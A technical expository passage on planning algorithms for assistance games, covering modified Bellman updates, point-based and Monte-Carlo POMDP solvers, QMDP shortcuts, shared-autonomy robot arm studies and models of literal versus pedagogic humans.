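Worst-case results describe the hardest games in a class, so a particular game may be much easier. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study games in which the human only announces the goal, with the same probability p at each step. The robot learns nothing about the goal until then, like a restaurant that prepares food before its first customer orders.

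The robot's belief is the prior before the announcement and certainty afterwards, so it never has to plan for anything in between. Turner and colleagues prove that it can choose its actions before the announcement by solving an ordinary MDP with discount factor (1 − p)γ and reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R_θ(s)] + p · E[V*_θ(s)].

Here V*_θ(s) is the value of starting in state s and acting optimally for a known goal θ, and both averages are over the prior. The first term rewards the robot for doing well on average now, and the second rewards it for staying in states from which it can serve whichever goal the human announces. With a finite list of goals, the robot solves one MDP for each goal and then one more.

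Some games with an active human are also easy to solve. Lazarski and Fisac identify conditions under which the robot learns the goal from the human's first action, so it has to plan for only one step of uncertainty.

For harder games, designers can settle for an approximate answer, but they can't expect a guarantee that covers every POMDP. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) show in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that, for several kinds of POMDP, a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best one. An algorithm without such a guarantee may still do well on the games people care about. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) accept in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* that rewriting an assistance game as a kind of POMDP does not make it tractable in general, but they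 value being able to use existing research on approximate planning in large POMDPs. Their modified form of value iteration solved cooking games with four recipes.

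## Computing the human's reply instead of searching over it

The coordinator's problem is slow to solve because every extra goal multiplies the number of decision rules. Malik and colleagues showed in 2018 that once a solver has fixed what the robot will do after each human action, it can work out directly what a human with each goal would do, without listing those rules. Their method changes the Bellman update, the step in the standard calculation for POMDPs that computes the value of a plan from the values of the shorter plans inside it.

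### α-vectors

A conditional plan σ for the robot consists of an action a^R and a table v, where v(a^H) is the plan the robot follows next if the human takes action a^H. The plan's α-vector lists what the plan is worth in every hidden state. Its entry α_σ(s, θ) is the expected return when the world is in state s, the goal is θ and the robot follows σ. Since the robot doesn't know θ, it averages over its belief, so the plan is worth

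Σ_θ b(θ) · α_σ(s, θ).

In the two-step cooking game with a human who ignores the robot, the best plan's α-vector had entries of 1 for a sandwich and 1/6 for soup. The alternative plan's α-vector had 1/2 for both.

A game with a fixed number of steps has only finitely many plans, even though there are infinitely many possible beliefs. A solver can therefore store one vector for each useful plan and find the best plan for any belief by comparing weighted averages of the vectors' entries.

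### Moving the maximum inside the sum

Suppose the world is in state s, the human's goal is θ and the robot follows σ. If she takes action a^H, the two players can expect

Q_σ(s, a^H; θ) = R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) · α_v(a^H)(s′, θ).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the average value of the robot's follow-up plan v(a^H), which the solver has already computed because it works backwards from the last step. If chance affects the world, the follow-up can also depend on the new state, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

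The coordinator would combine the robot's plan with every decision rule δ and keep the best combination. At belief b, this is worth

max_δ Σ_θ b(θ) · Q_σ(s, δ(θ); θ).

Each term of the sum involves only one entry of the rule, and the coordinator can fill in each entry without affecting the others. The best rule is therefore the one that makes every term as large as possible:

max_δ Σ_θ b(θ) · Q_σ(s, δ(θ); θ) = Σ_θ b(θ) · max_a^H Q_σ(s, a^H; θ).

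The left side compares |A^H|^|Θ| rules, while the right side compares |A^H| actions for each goal. With four actions and ten recipes, that is about a million rules on the left and 40 values of Q on the right.

On the right side, the human's best action doesn't depend on b. The robot's belief still influences her, but only through the plan the robot chooses. The solver can therefore work out her reply once for each plan and store the result in the plan's α-vector:

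α_σ(s, θ) = max_a^H Q_σ(s, a^H; θ).

This is the modified Bellman update. The solver can't move the robot's choice inside the sum in the same way, because the robot has to follow one plan for all the goals it has not ruled out.

The human in this update knows the robot's whole plan, including what it would do after actions she doesn't take. Her behaviour depends on that plan, so the solver can't write it into the environment beforehand as it does in an assistance POMDP.

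Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use the same step for single-round games. They search only over the assistant's policies and pair each one with the human's best reply.

### Why the result is still optimal

Malik and colleagues prove that value iteration with the modified update finds an optimal policy for any assistance game. They argue that the human knows θ, so she can calculate her own values from the α-vectors. Because the update takes the maximum of these values, it never discards her best action.

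We can show this by working backwards from the last step. Suppose the vectors for all the follow-up plans are correct. For any decision rule δ, Q_σ(s, δ(θ); θ) is at most α_σ(s, θ) for every state s and goal θ. So no entry of δ's vector is higher than the corresponding entry of the new vector, and δ can't do better at any belief. The rule that picks the best action for each goal matches the new vector exactly, so the players can achieve the values in it. The same reasoning then applies to the step before.

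A second theorem shows that the update reduces the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|, the number of decision rules.

### The two-recipe game by hand

In the solution Malik and colleagues describe for the sandwich and soup game, the robot starts with meat. The human then adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. A person cooking alone would never wait, because waiting brings neither dish closer. Here the robot infers from the wait that she doesn't want soup.

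The update reproduces this in the two-step game. Consider a robot plan that starts with meat, then adds bread if the human waited and tomatoes if she did anything else. The solver first works out the last step. If the human waited, for example, there is one meat on the counter and the robot is about to add bread. A human who wants a sandwich can finish it by adding bread too, so the value is 1. Soup would still need three portions, so its value is 0. Doing the same for her other first actions gives:

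| Human's first action | Robot's second action | Value for a sandwich | Value for soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| meat | tomatoes | 0 | 0 |
| bread | tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| tomatoes | tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| waits | bread | 1 | 0 |

The maximum in each of the last two columns is 1, so the plan's α-vector is (1, 1). The solver has compared eight numbers without listing the 16 decision rules. A human who wants a sandwich has to wait, because this robot would take bread as a sign of soup. If she wants soup, bread and tomatoes are equally good first moves.

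However, the human doesn't need to teach in this game. The robot can also get the right dish every time by adding meat and then bread, whatever she does. If she wants a sandwich, she adds the other portion of bread at either step, and if she wants soup, she adds tomatoes twice. Malik and colleagues write that choosing an ingredient is more likely to confuse the robot than waiting, but in the two-step game, whether it does depends on which optimal plan the robot follows.

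Other recipes do force the robot to learn. Suppose one dish needs one meat and three breads, and the other needs one meat and three tomatoes. Each player must add two useful portions, but the dishes share only the meat, so no fixed pair of robot actions works for both. The robot's second action must therefore depend on the human's first action.

### Humans who do not always choose the best action

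The maximum in the update assumes a human who never makes a mistake. Malik and colleagues relax this by replacing the maximum with an average:

α_σ(s, θ) = Σ_a^H π_H(a^H | Q_σ(s, ·; θ)) · Q_σ(s, a^H; θ).

Here π_H can be any known rule that turns the values of her actions into probabilities, such as Boltzmann-rational choice or usually taking the best action and occasionally picking one at random. She still takes the robot's plan into account, because the robot's responses determine the values of her actions. Fisac and colleagues' earlier value iteration allowed only Boltzmann-rational humans and stored values for a grid of beliefs.

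The optimality proof doesn't carry over to this version, because it relies on the maximum. A better follow-up plan can never lower the value of the whole plan when the human is perfect, but it can when she is imperfect, because it may make her mistakes more likely.

Suppose a human with β = 3 chooses between a good action worth 1 and a bad action whose value depends on the robot's follow-up. If the follow-up is worth 0, she takes the bad action about 5% of the time, and the average value is 0.95. If the follow-up is worth 0.5, she loses less by taking the bad action, so she takes it about 18% of the time and the average value falls to 0.91. The robot would do best to commit to the worse follow-up, even though it would have no reason to carry it out after she had made the mistake.

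Solvers normally discard any follow-up plan that is worse than the alternatives at every belief, so here they could discard part of the best plan. They still correctly calculate the value of each plan they keep.

### Exact value iteration

Malik and colleagues put the update into three solvers. The first is exact value iteration, which builds long plans out of shorter ones and prunes those that are not the best at any belief. Only the calculation of each plan's α-vector changes. The experiments used versions of the cooking game with different numbers of recipes and ingredients. With two ingredients, the solvers took the following times to find the best robot policy:

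| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

On a computer with 16 GB of memory, the modified update was about 63 times faster with two recipes and about 3,600 times faster with three. These gains are larger than the theorem's factors, which are 9 and 27 for three actions per player, probably because the theorem compares a single step. Extra plans at one step multiply the combinations at the next, and pruning takes longer with more plans to compare.

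Adding ingredients slowed both solvers more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard solver hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. If |Γ| plans remain at one step, the modified solver still has |A^R| × |Γ|^|A^H| candidates at the next. This count no longer depends on the number of goals, but it still grows exponentially with the number of human actions.

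### Point-based value iteration

Exact value iteration keeps every plan that is best at some belief, including beliefs the robot will never hold. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) describes point-based value iteration (PBVI), which needs less computation. It stores a limited set of beliefs and keeps only the best α-vector it finds for each one.

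The solver improves these vectors in a step called a backup. At each stored belief, it considers every action the agent could take and, for each observation that might follow, picks the stored vector with the highest expected value. It then adds up the results for each action and keeps the action with the highest total. A backup takes polynomial time, and the number of vectors never exceeds the number of stored beliefs.

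Between rounds of backups, the solver adds new beliefs. It simulates one step from each stored belief under each action and keeps the resulting belief farthest from those it already has. One can stop the solver at any time and use its current plan.

Pineau and colleagues also bound the error. Let δ_B be the greatest distance from any belief the agent could reach to the nearest stored one, where distance means the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Then the error in the value is at most

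(R_max − R_min) · δ_B / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for one step.

In the proof, b′ is the belief where a backup makes its worst error, and b is the nearest stored belief. The solver keeps the vector that is best at b, so the missing vector can be better at b′ only by an amount that depends on the distance between the two beliefs. The total value of any plan lies in a range of width (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ), so one backup loses at most that width times δ_B. Errors from later steps shrink by a factor of γ at each step, and summing them gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

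The guarantee is weak. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95, the error is at most 400 × δ_B. To guarantee an error below 0.1 with just two goals, the solver would need about 4,000 beliefs for each world state. Pineau and colleagues still found good plans with few beliefs, sometimes fewer than the number of states.

### Why the point-based version needs care

PBVI is fast because it chooses a follow-up for each observation separately. This works when the follow-ups don't affect which observation the agent receives. In an assistance game, the observation is the human's action, and she chooses it by comparing all the follow-ups. If the robot changes what it would do after she chooses bread, it may also change how often she waits.

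The backup formula in Malik and colleagues' paper still chooses a vector for each human action separately. For each action and each stored vector, it calculates how likely the human is to take that action if the robot used the same vector whatever she did. It then picks the best vector for each action and adds the results, so different terms of the sum can assume different human behaviour.

In the cooking game, the formula can give a value higher than the players can earn. Suppose the robot starts with meat and knows that the human wants a sandwich. If the robot's follow-up is to wait, the human has to start with bread, so the formula counts 1 for bread. If the follow-up is to add bread, she can start by adding bread or by waiting. Assuming she splits ties evenly, the formula counts another 1/2 for waiting. The total is 1.5, but the players can't earn more than 1.

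It is unclear whether the experiments used this formula. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix goes through the stored vectors one at a time, but it refers to a separate follow-up for each human action and doesn't specify how to choose the follow-ups.

A correct backup has to choose the whole table of follow-ups at once:

max_v Σ_θ b(θ) · max_a^H Q_σ(s, a^H; θ), where σ = (a^R, v).

With 100 stored vectors and four human actions, there are 100 million tables for each robot action. The solver could instead list the human's decision rules, as the older approach does. A fixed rule determines what the human does for each goal, so the solver can again choose each follow-up separately. With few goals there are few rules, so an exact point-based backup may take less computation this way.

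Probably no fast method always finds the best table, because choosing a follow-up for each human action is the same kind of problem as choosing a toolbox for each button in the one-round signalling game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible reward in such games.

Over many rounds, the average reward of the paper's learning algorithms approaches at least that 63%. The algorithms rely on diminishing returns. For any goal, the human uses only the most valuable pairing of her action with the assistant's reply, so another good pairing adds less when she already has several.

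Malik and colleagues state the same error bound for their version of PBVI as for the original. Their proof treats the follow-up vector as part of the hidden state, which fixes the human's behaviour and makes each backup an ordinary POMDP backup. But the robot chooses its follow-ups, and an agent in a POMDP can't choose its hidden state, so the proof doesn't justify choosing them separately. With a perfect human, the bound holds if the solver chooses the whole table at once, because it then gets the same value at each stored belief as an ordinary backup of the coordinator's problem.

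Whatever the status of its guarantee, adapted PBVI matched or beat standard PBVI in the experiments, where each solver had one hour. With three or four ingredients, both reached the maximum value of 0.9025, which is a reward of 1 discounted over two steps at γ = 0.95. With five ingredients, standard PBVI found only a plan worth 0, while the adapted version reached the maximum with five, six and seven. With four recipes, the adapted version reached 0.68 and the standard one 0.45.

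### Planning by simulation

The third solver, POMCP, plans while the agent is acting by simulating many possible futures from the current situation, instead of computing α-vectors. It needs only a simulator that can produce a next state, observation and reward. Silver and Veness designed it for problems with too many states to list, and in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* they used it on a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states.

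POMCP builds a tree in which each node is a history, meaning a sequence of actions and observations. Each simulation goes through these stages:

1. The solver draws a hidden state at random from the current belief.
2. It moves down the tree from the current history h. At each node, it picks the action a with the highest value of V(ha) + c · √(log N(h) / N(ha)). V(ha) is the average return so far after taking a, N counts visits and c sets how much to explore. The second term is large for actions it has rarely tried.
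3. When it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node and plays out the rest of the game with a simple policy, such as random actions.
4. It uses the total reward to update the averages at every node it passed through.

After the last simulation, the agent takes the action with the highest average. It then makes a real observation, moves to the matching node and discards the rest of the tree. The hidden states from simulations that passed through that node become its new belief.

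Silver and Veness prove that, if the belief is correct and c is suitable, the estimated values converge to the optimal ones. The average error at a node shrinks roughly in proportion to log N(h)/N(h).

POMCP handles many states well but many actions badly, because it has to try each action repeatedly. With four recipes and four ingredients, each player has five actions, so the coordinator has 5⁴ × 5 = 3,125 joint actions. In 30,000 simulations, the solver can try each joint action fewer than ten times on average, even at the first step.

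In the adapted version, the solver chooses only the robot's action in this way and simulates the human's reply. At each node, it keeps a separate average for every combination of goal and human action. When a simulation has drawn goal θ, the solver chooses the human's action using the averages for θ, again with a bonus for rarely tried actions. As the averages improve, the simulated human's replies get closer to the best she can make.

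Malik and colleagues prove a convergence result with the same error rate as the original. They argue that the solver tries every human action infinitely often, so its estimates of those actions' values become correct. The human then behaves like part of a fixed environment, and the earlier theorem applies. But the values of her actions depend on the robot's plan, which the solver is still changing in response to her. As Hadfield-Menell's lava example shows, two policies can be best responses to each other without being the joint optimum. Malik and colleagues don't explain why the search can't settle on such a pair.

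The experiments compared the adapted solver with standard POMCP and with FV-POMCP, a tree-search method for teams whose members can see each other's behaviour. With four recipes, four ingredients and 30,000 simulations, they reached these values:

| Solver | Average value |
|---|---|
| POMCP | 0.43 ± 0.18 |
| FV-POMCP | 0.51 ± 0.12 |
| Adapted POMCP | 0.63 ± 0.22 |

The ranges overlap, so this result alone is modest evidence. The differences were clearer in games with two recipes and more ingredients. POMCP did poorly with more than four ingredients, and FV-POMCP's results varied widely. With six or seven ingredients, only the adapted solver succeeded within 30,000 simulations. One of the cooking games that Malik and colleagues solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

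Malik and colleagues also tested the solvers on a version of RockSample, a standard planning problem in which a Mars rover moves around a grid, here 5 × 5 with four rocks. A scientist steers the rover for part of the day, and it chooses its own route for the rest. Only the scientist knows how valuable each type of rock is, so the rover has to learn this from where she steers it. When the rover could take more than one step by itself, POMCP and FV-POMCP ran out of memory almost immediately. The adapted solver handled two steps for each player within two hours. Malik and colleagues call the resulting policy optimal, though a finite number of simulations can't guarantee that. They limited a later pilot study with people to two-step games because POMCP couldn't guarantee consistent solution quality for longer ones.

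### What still grows

The update removes the list of decision rules, but the robot's belief still gains a dimension for every possible goal, and its plans still grow with the number of steps and human actions. Laidlaw and colleagues count this work among small-scale studies with around ten or fewer possible goals.

Malik and colleagues point out that the update should work with newer solvers based on PBVI and POMCP, such as SARSOP and DESPOT. It is also compatible with methods that reduce computation by tracking a belief only over the hidden part of the state.

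Lazarski and Fisac designed their 2026 solver to be fast enough to run while the robot is helping. It still models the human and the robot as reasoning about each other, but it stops that reasoning after a limited number of rounds and plans only a short way ahead. The solution is still exact in games where one step is enough to reveal the goal.

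## Approximations that assume the uncertainty will soon end

The solvers described so far spend much of their computation planning for everything the robot might learn later. Many assistants that people have tried out use a shortcut instead. The designer fixes the human's policy, as in an assistance POMDP, and the robot picks each action as if it will learn the goal immediately afterwards. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling described this method, called QMDP, in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995). Some researchers also call it hindsight optimization.

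### Averaging over the goals

A QMDP planner solves the ordinary MDP that the robot would face under each possible goal. This gives Q_θ(s, a^R), the expected return if the robot takes action a^R now and then acts optimally, knowing that the goal is θ. The robot averages these values over its belief,

Q_QMDP(s, b, a^R) = Σ_θ b(θ) · Q_θ(s, a^R),

and takes the action with the highest score. After the human's next action, it updates its belief and scores its actions again. With twenty goals, the planner solves twenty MDPs and never has to cover the 19-dimensional space of beliefs.

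Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, derive the method by swapping the order of two operations. In terms of rewards, the swap is

max_π Σ_θ b(θ) · V^π_θ(s) ≤ Σ_θ b(θ) · max_π V^π_θ(s).

Here V^π_θ(s) is the value of robot policy π when the goal is θ. On the left, the robot has to choose one policy for all the goals, while on the right it can choose a different policy for each. The robot's maximum, unlike the human's in the modified Bellman update, can't move inside the sum without error, so QMDP can overestimate how much reward the robot will get but never underestimates it.

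An overestimate does no harm if the best action still gets the highest score. In the two-step cooking game, with a human who adds needed ingredients at random, the robot's possible first actions have these values:

| First action | Value for a sandwich | Value for soup | QMDP score at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| bread | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| meat | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| wait | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |
| tomatoes | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

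The robot adds bread, which is also the first step of the best plan. At the second step, it can no longer use anything it learns later, so the averages are exact and it completes the best plan. It earns the optimal 7/12, even though the score of 3/4 was too high.

QMDP does badly when the robot has to give up reward to get information. Suppose both dishes are ready and the robot has three steps to serve one of them, which ends the game. Serving the dish the human wants earns a reward of 10, serving the other earns 0, and she is equally likely to want either. She gives no hints. At each step before serving, the robot can wait, which reduces its reward by 2, or ask her which dish she wants, which reduces it by 3.

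| First action | QMDP score | True value if the robot then plays optimally |
|---|---|---|
| serve either dish | 5 | 5 |
| ask | −3 + 10 = 7 | 7 |
| wait | −2 + 10 = 8 | 5 |

The QMDP robot waits, because it plans as if it will know the dish at the next step anyway. When that step comes, its belief hasn't changed, so it waits again. At the last step it serves a dish at random, for an average total of 5 − 4 = 1. It would have earned 7 by asking. QMDP assigns no value to the answer, so it would score an irrelevant remark with a penalty of 3 the same as the question. The robot makes the same mistake if it has to stop working to watch what the human reaches for, and stopping carries a larger penalty than continuing.

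### Opening doors and fetching ingredients

Fern and colleagues built an assistant that scores its options this way, including doing nothing. An action that would help with one goal but hinder several others gets a low average score, so an uncertain assistant often does nothing.

Their assistant also learned how each person behaves. It started from a Boltzmann-rational model, treated that model as a number of imaginary observations, and added real observations to them. Suppose the starting model counts as ten observations and gives an action a probability of 0.6. If the person then takes that action ten times out of ten, the estimate rises to 16/20, or 0.8.

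Every change to this model also changes the MDPs, which take time to solve again. Fern and colleagues therefore tried scoring actions with policy rollouts, which take less computation. The assistant simulates taking an action once and then leaving the human to finish the task alone, and it averages the cost over several runs. QMDP instead assumes perfect help from the next step onwards.

Twelve computer science students tested the assistant in two games. In the first, they crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch things such as wood or gold, and had to open a door to enter each square. The assistant could open doors for them. Compared with the fewest actions the students would have needed alone, the QMDP version saved 51% and the rollout version 55%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

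In the second game, which had eight recipes, Fern and colleagues let the assistant fetch, mix and heat ingredients but not pour them, because pouring could not be undone. QMDP saved 54% of the actions and rollouts saved 64%. The QMDP assistant tended to hold back until it was nearly sure of the recipe, probably because it expected to know the recipe at the next step and so had little to lose by waiting. The rollout assistant helped earlier, probably because it expected to give no more help later.

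Fern and colleagues also combined these scores with a search over how the belief might change in the next few steps. In the serving example, adding one step of search to QMDP is enough to make asking score higher than waiting. The value of waiting falls to −2 + 8 = 6, because the search accounts for waiting leaving the belief unchanged, while the value of asking stays at 7.

With simulated users, the deepest search in the door game raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but it also raised the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen game, searching made no significant difference. The assistant couldn't ask questions in either game, so these tests left out the kind of action that QMDP handles worst.

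The third test used records of 810 requests to open or save a file, in a system with 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders and revised its suggestions after each click. A simulated user needed 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 using an earlier tool for the same job and 2.6 using the standard Windows dialogue.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applied QMDP to a robot arm that a person steers with joysticks. Many earlier systems predicted a single goal and gave little or no help until they were confident of it. With QMDP, the arm can start moving towards a group of objects before it knows which one the person wants.

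The arm has to respond immediately, so the planner must calculate values quickly. Javdani and colleagues calculated each goal's value as if the user would let go and the robot would finish alone. For a simple cost based on distance, this gives a formula that the robot can evaluate 50 times a second. If there are several ways to grasp an object, the planner uses the one with the lowest remaining cost.

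The robot updates its belief using only the joystick input and ignores how the arm moves. Otherwise it would move the arm towards the object it thought most likely, then count that movement as evidence that it was right.

Ten people with experience in robotics used the system to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They also used a blending method, which predicts one goal and adds more help as its confidence grows. They were significantly faster with QMDP and moved the joysticks less. But they leaned towards blending, with an average preference of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (QMDP), though with so few people this was not statistically significant. They did feel significantly more in control with blending. One disliked the feeling that the QMDP system had "a mind of its own", and another complained of unexpected movements.

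Javdani and colleagues found a different preference in a 2017 study with a harder task. Participants steered a fork on a robot arm towards one of three bites of food, using a joystick that controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time. The 22 people in the analysis succeeded more often and finished faster with QMDP than with blending or no help. They also ranked QMDP above blending, although they again felt less in control.

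Blending gave help only 31% of the time because its predictor was rarely confident enough. The hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the start, when blending gave no help. A fully automatic arm was fastest, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained of not getting the marshmallow they wanted.

The QMDP arm had its own problem when the camera misjudged where a bite was. The arm kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it. The user's actual target was not among the robot's possible goals, so the robot could not infer it however the user steered.

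In another experiment, a robot stamped boxes while a person tied ribbons around them. The robot used QMDP to work towards boxes the person was unlikely to want next. People spent less time waiting for the robot and less time with their hands dangerously close to it than when it predicted one box and committed to a plan. Results for total working time were mixed, partly because the robot that committed to a plan could use a better motion planner.

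### Following ambiguous instructions

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) added spoken instructions. Its assistant, CLIPS, assumes that the human plans for both players, carries out her own part and sometimes mentions a few of the planned steps. It also assumes her choices are Boltzmann-rational, but over pairs of actions, one for each player.

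Suppose she says "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. For each possible goal, CLIPS considers the plans she might have in mind and the steps she might mention. A large language model estimates how likely she would be to describe those steps in those words. CLIPS multiplies this by the probability of the actions she has taken, so the direction she is walking can show which key she means.

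As with the robot arm, the assistant must not treat its own behaviour as evidence about the goal. If it has stood still so far and takes this to be part of the human's plan, it may conclude that she has chosen a goal she doesn't need help with. CLIPS therefore updates its belief only on what she does and says.

CLIPS then uses QMDP to choose the action with the lowest average remaining cost. In one puzzle with two red doors, the human asks CLIPS to unlock a red door, and it opens the one that leads to two of the gems she might want.

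Tan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with keys and gems and on 25 simulated household tasks. This is the average probability that each method gave to the true goal:

| Method | Keys and gems | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | not tested |
| Human observers | 0.67 | not tested |

No method could reach 1 in every puzzle, because the evidence sometimes fitted several goals. In the key puzzles, the other methods' plans took 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps as those made with CLIPS. GPT-4V is an old model, so its score doesn't show what current models can do. The comparison with the "instructions only" and "actions only" versions is more informative, because they use the same planner with part of the evidence removed.

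These tests measured inference better than they measured planning under uncertainty. CLIPS fixed its belief after the instruction, so it learned nothing more while helping a simulated human. Tan and colleagues write that confused people ask questions, and that an assistant would need to plan over its future beliefs to do the same.

### Newer methods

CLIPS and the earlier systems all work through a list of goals. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues did without such a list by using a tree search guided by a neural network.

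*More Than Irrational* (2025) considers users whose memories and beliefs may be wrong. The assistant has to infer a mental state that keeps changing, and it learns a policy for choosing which past observation to remind the user of. QMDP would be a poor fit because the assistant can't expect to find out at the next step exactly what the user remembers.

Lazarski and Fisac extend QMDP's assumption to both players in their 2026 solver.

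### When the shortcut is close to optimal

QMDP is exact if the robot will learn the goal after its next action, whatever that action is. Turner and colleagues study a game in which the human announces the goal with probability p at each step, and their solution reduces to QMDP when p = 1. When p is smaller, a QMDP robot may wait too long. Suppose the robot in the serving example can't ask, but the human may announce her dish after each wait. Serving immediately is worth 5, and waiting once and then serving is worth −2 + 10p + 5(1 − p). Waiting once is therefore better only if p is above 2/5, but the QMDP robot waits even if p is 0.

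QMDP is also exact if a single policy is best for every goal the robot considers possible, because the two sides of the inequality are then equal. This condition nearly holds for the robot arm when all the objects lie in the same direction.

Most tasks fall somewhere in between. QMDP is likely to do well on them if the human's ordinary behaviour reveals the goal before the robot has to commit, and if early mistakes are easy to undo. Javdani and colleagues argue that steering a robot arm is such a task, because the user provides input all the time, and that input tends to show which goal the user wants when the goals call for different movements. To gather information deliberately, the arm would have to move to a place where the user would steer differently for each goal, even if that meant a detour. They expect people to find this frustrating.

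Designers can use simulation to check how much the robot could be losing in a particular game. The highest QMDP score at the start is at least as high as the best possible return, so subtracting the robot's average return in simulation from that score gives an upper bound on how much better any other policy could do. In the cooking game the bound is 3/4 − 7/12 = 1/6, although no policy does better than the robot's. In the serving game the bound is 8 − 1 = 7, and the best policy does better by 6.

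This check covers only the human that the designer assumed. Fern et al. and Javdani et al. assumed a literal human who makes some mistakes. The human in CLIPS expects help and talks about her plan, which makes her partly pedagogic, but she doesn't compare actions or sentences by what the assistant would infer from them.

Not everyone in the 2015 arm study behaved like the human the model assumed. Some who liked the QMDP system let the arm do most of the work and made only small corrections, while others who preferred blending often steered against it. Javdani and colleagues wrote that they hoped to extend their model to a game in which the user also adapts to the robot.

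## Literal and pedagogic humans, and the robots that expect them

The people who let the robot arm do most of the work and those who steered against it were all reacting to what they thought it would do. To plan for such people, a designer has to decide how much to assume the human reasons about the robot, and how much the robot should account for that reasoning.

### Four players

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe four players, each of whom reasons about the one before:

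- The literal human pursues the goal and ignores what the robot will infer from her actions.
- The literal robot assumes the human is literal, infers the goal on that basis and does what is best given its belief.
- The pedagogic human chooses her actions to teach the literal robot.
- The pragmatic robot assumes the human is pedagogic and infers the goal on that basis. Milli and Dragan call it the pedagogic robot.

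In symbols, H₀ is the literal human's policy, and for every level k

R_k = BR(H_k), H_{k+1} = IR(R_k).

BR is a best response, and IR is an "improving response", meaning any policy that does at least as well with R_k as H_k did. The definition requires a best response only from the robot, because a designer can program it to respond optimally, while people may teach clumsily. The literal players are H₀ and R₀, and the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot are H₁ and R₁. Lazarski and Fisac number the same players H0, R1, H2 and R3.

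Lazarski and Fisac also give a formula for each player's choices. Their literal human is Boltzmann-rational and values each action as if she had to do the whole job alone:

π_lit(a^H | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q_alone(s, a^H; θ)).

The literal robot puts π_lit into Bayes' rule and favours responses with a high average value under the resulting belief. The pedagogic human works out how this robot would respond to each of her actions, and values the action accordingly:

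Q_ped(s, b, a^H; θ) = Σ_a^R π_R(a^R | s, b, a^H) · Q*(s, a^H, a^R; θ).

Here π_R is the literal robot's policy, and Q* is the value of the two actions if both players know the goal from then on. The pedagogic human chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with Q_ped in place of Q_alone. The pragmatic robot then uses her policy in Bayes' rule instead of π_lit. The robot's belief b appears in Q_ped but not in Q_alone, so a change in that belief can change the pedagogic human's behaviour but not the literal human's.

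A literal human can act as if the robot already knew the goal, rather than as if she were alone, and Fisac and colleagues model her this way. In their simulated kitchen, only the robot can toast bread or purée tomatoes, so a human who planned to work alone could never finish a dish that needs toast. Their literal human slices the bread and expects the robot to toast it. Like the literal human in Lazarski and Fisac's work, she doesn't consider what the robot will infer.

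### Grass and pavement

Milli and Dragan illustrate the four players with a human who can reach her destination over grass or along a pavement. Both routes are equally good for her if grass is allowed. The robot knows that pavement is always allowed and initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to grass being allowed.

If grass is allowed, the literal human takes each route with probability 1/2. If it isn't, she always takes the pavement. A literal robot that sees her on the grass can be certain that grass is allowed. If it sees her on the pavement, its belief that grass is allowed falls to

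(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

The pedagogic human anticipates how the literal robot will interpret her choice. When grass is allowed, she always walks on it, because that makes the literal robot certain that grass is allowed, while taking the pavement would leave it giving that only a 1/3 probability. When grass is not allowed, she takes the pavement. The pragmatic robot expects this behavior, so if it sees her on the pavement, it concludes that grass is not allowed.

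| Route the human takes | Literal robot's belief that grass is allowed | Pragmatic robot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| grass | 1 | 1 |
| pavement | 1/3 | 0 |

The pragmatic robot learns more from her choice of the pavement because it also treats her avoiding the grass as evidence. If she is a literal human who just happened to choose the pavement, the robot is overconfident.

### Two reasons to teach

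A human might teach a robot because she wants it to have the right belief, or because a better-informed robot will get her a better result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this distinction to separate assistance games from earlier research on optimal teaching. The objective in optimal teaching is efficient learning, which in an assistance game is only a means to the shared reward.

Milli and Dragan's framework covers both. After a demonstration, the robot can either act, in which case the payoff is the reward it earns, or report its estimate of the goal, in which case the payoff is its accuracy. In their model of a human teacher, the reward at each step is

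r′ = r + κ · (b_{t+1}(θ) − b_t(θ)),

where b_t(θ) is the probability that a literal robot gives to the true goal at step t. The number κ sets how much the human cares about the robot's belief for its own sake. Without discounting, the bonuses over a whole demonstration add up to κ times the total change in that probability.

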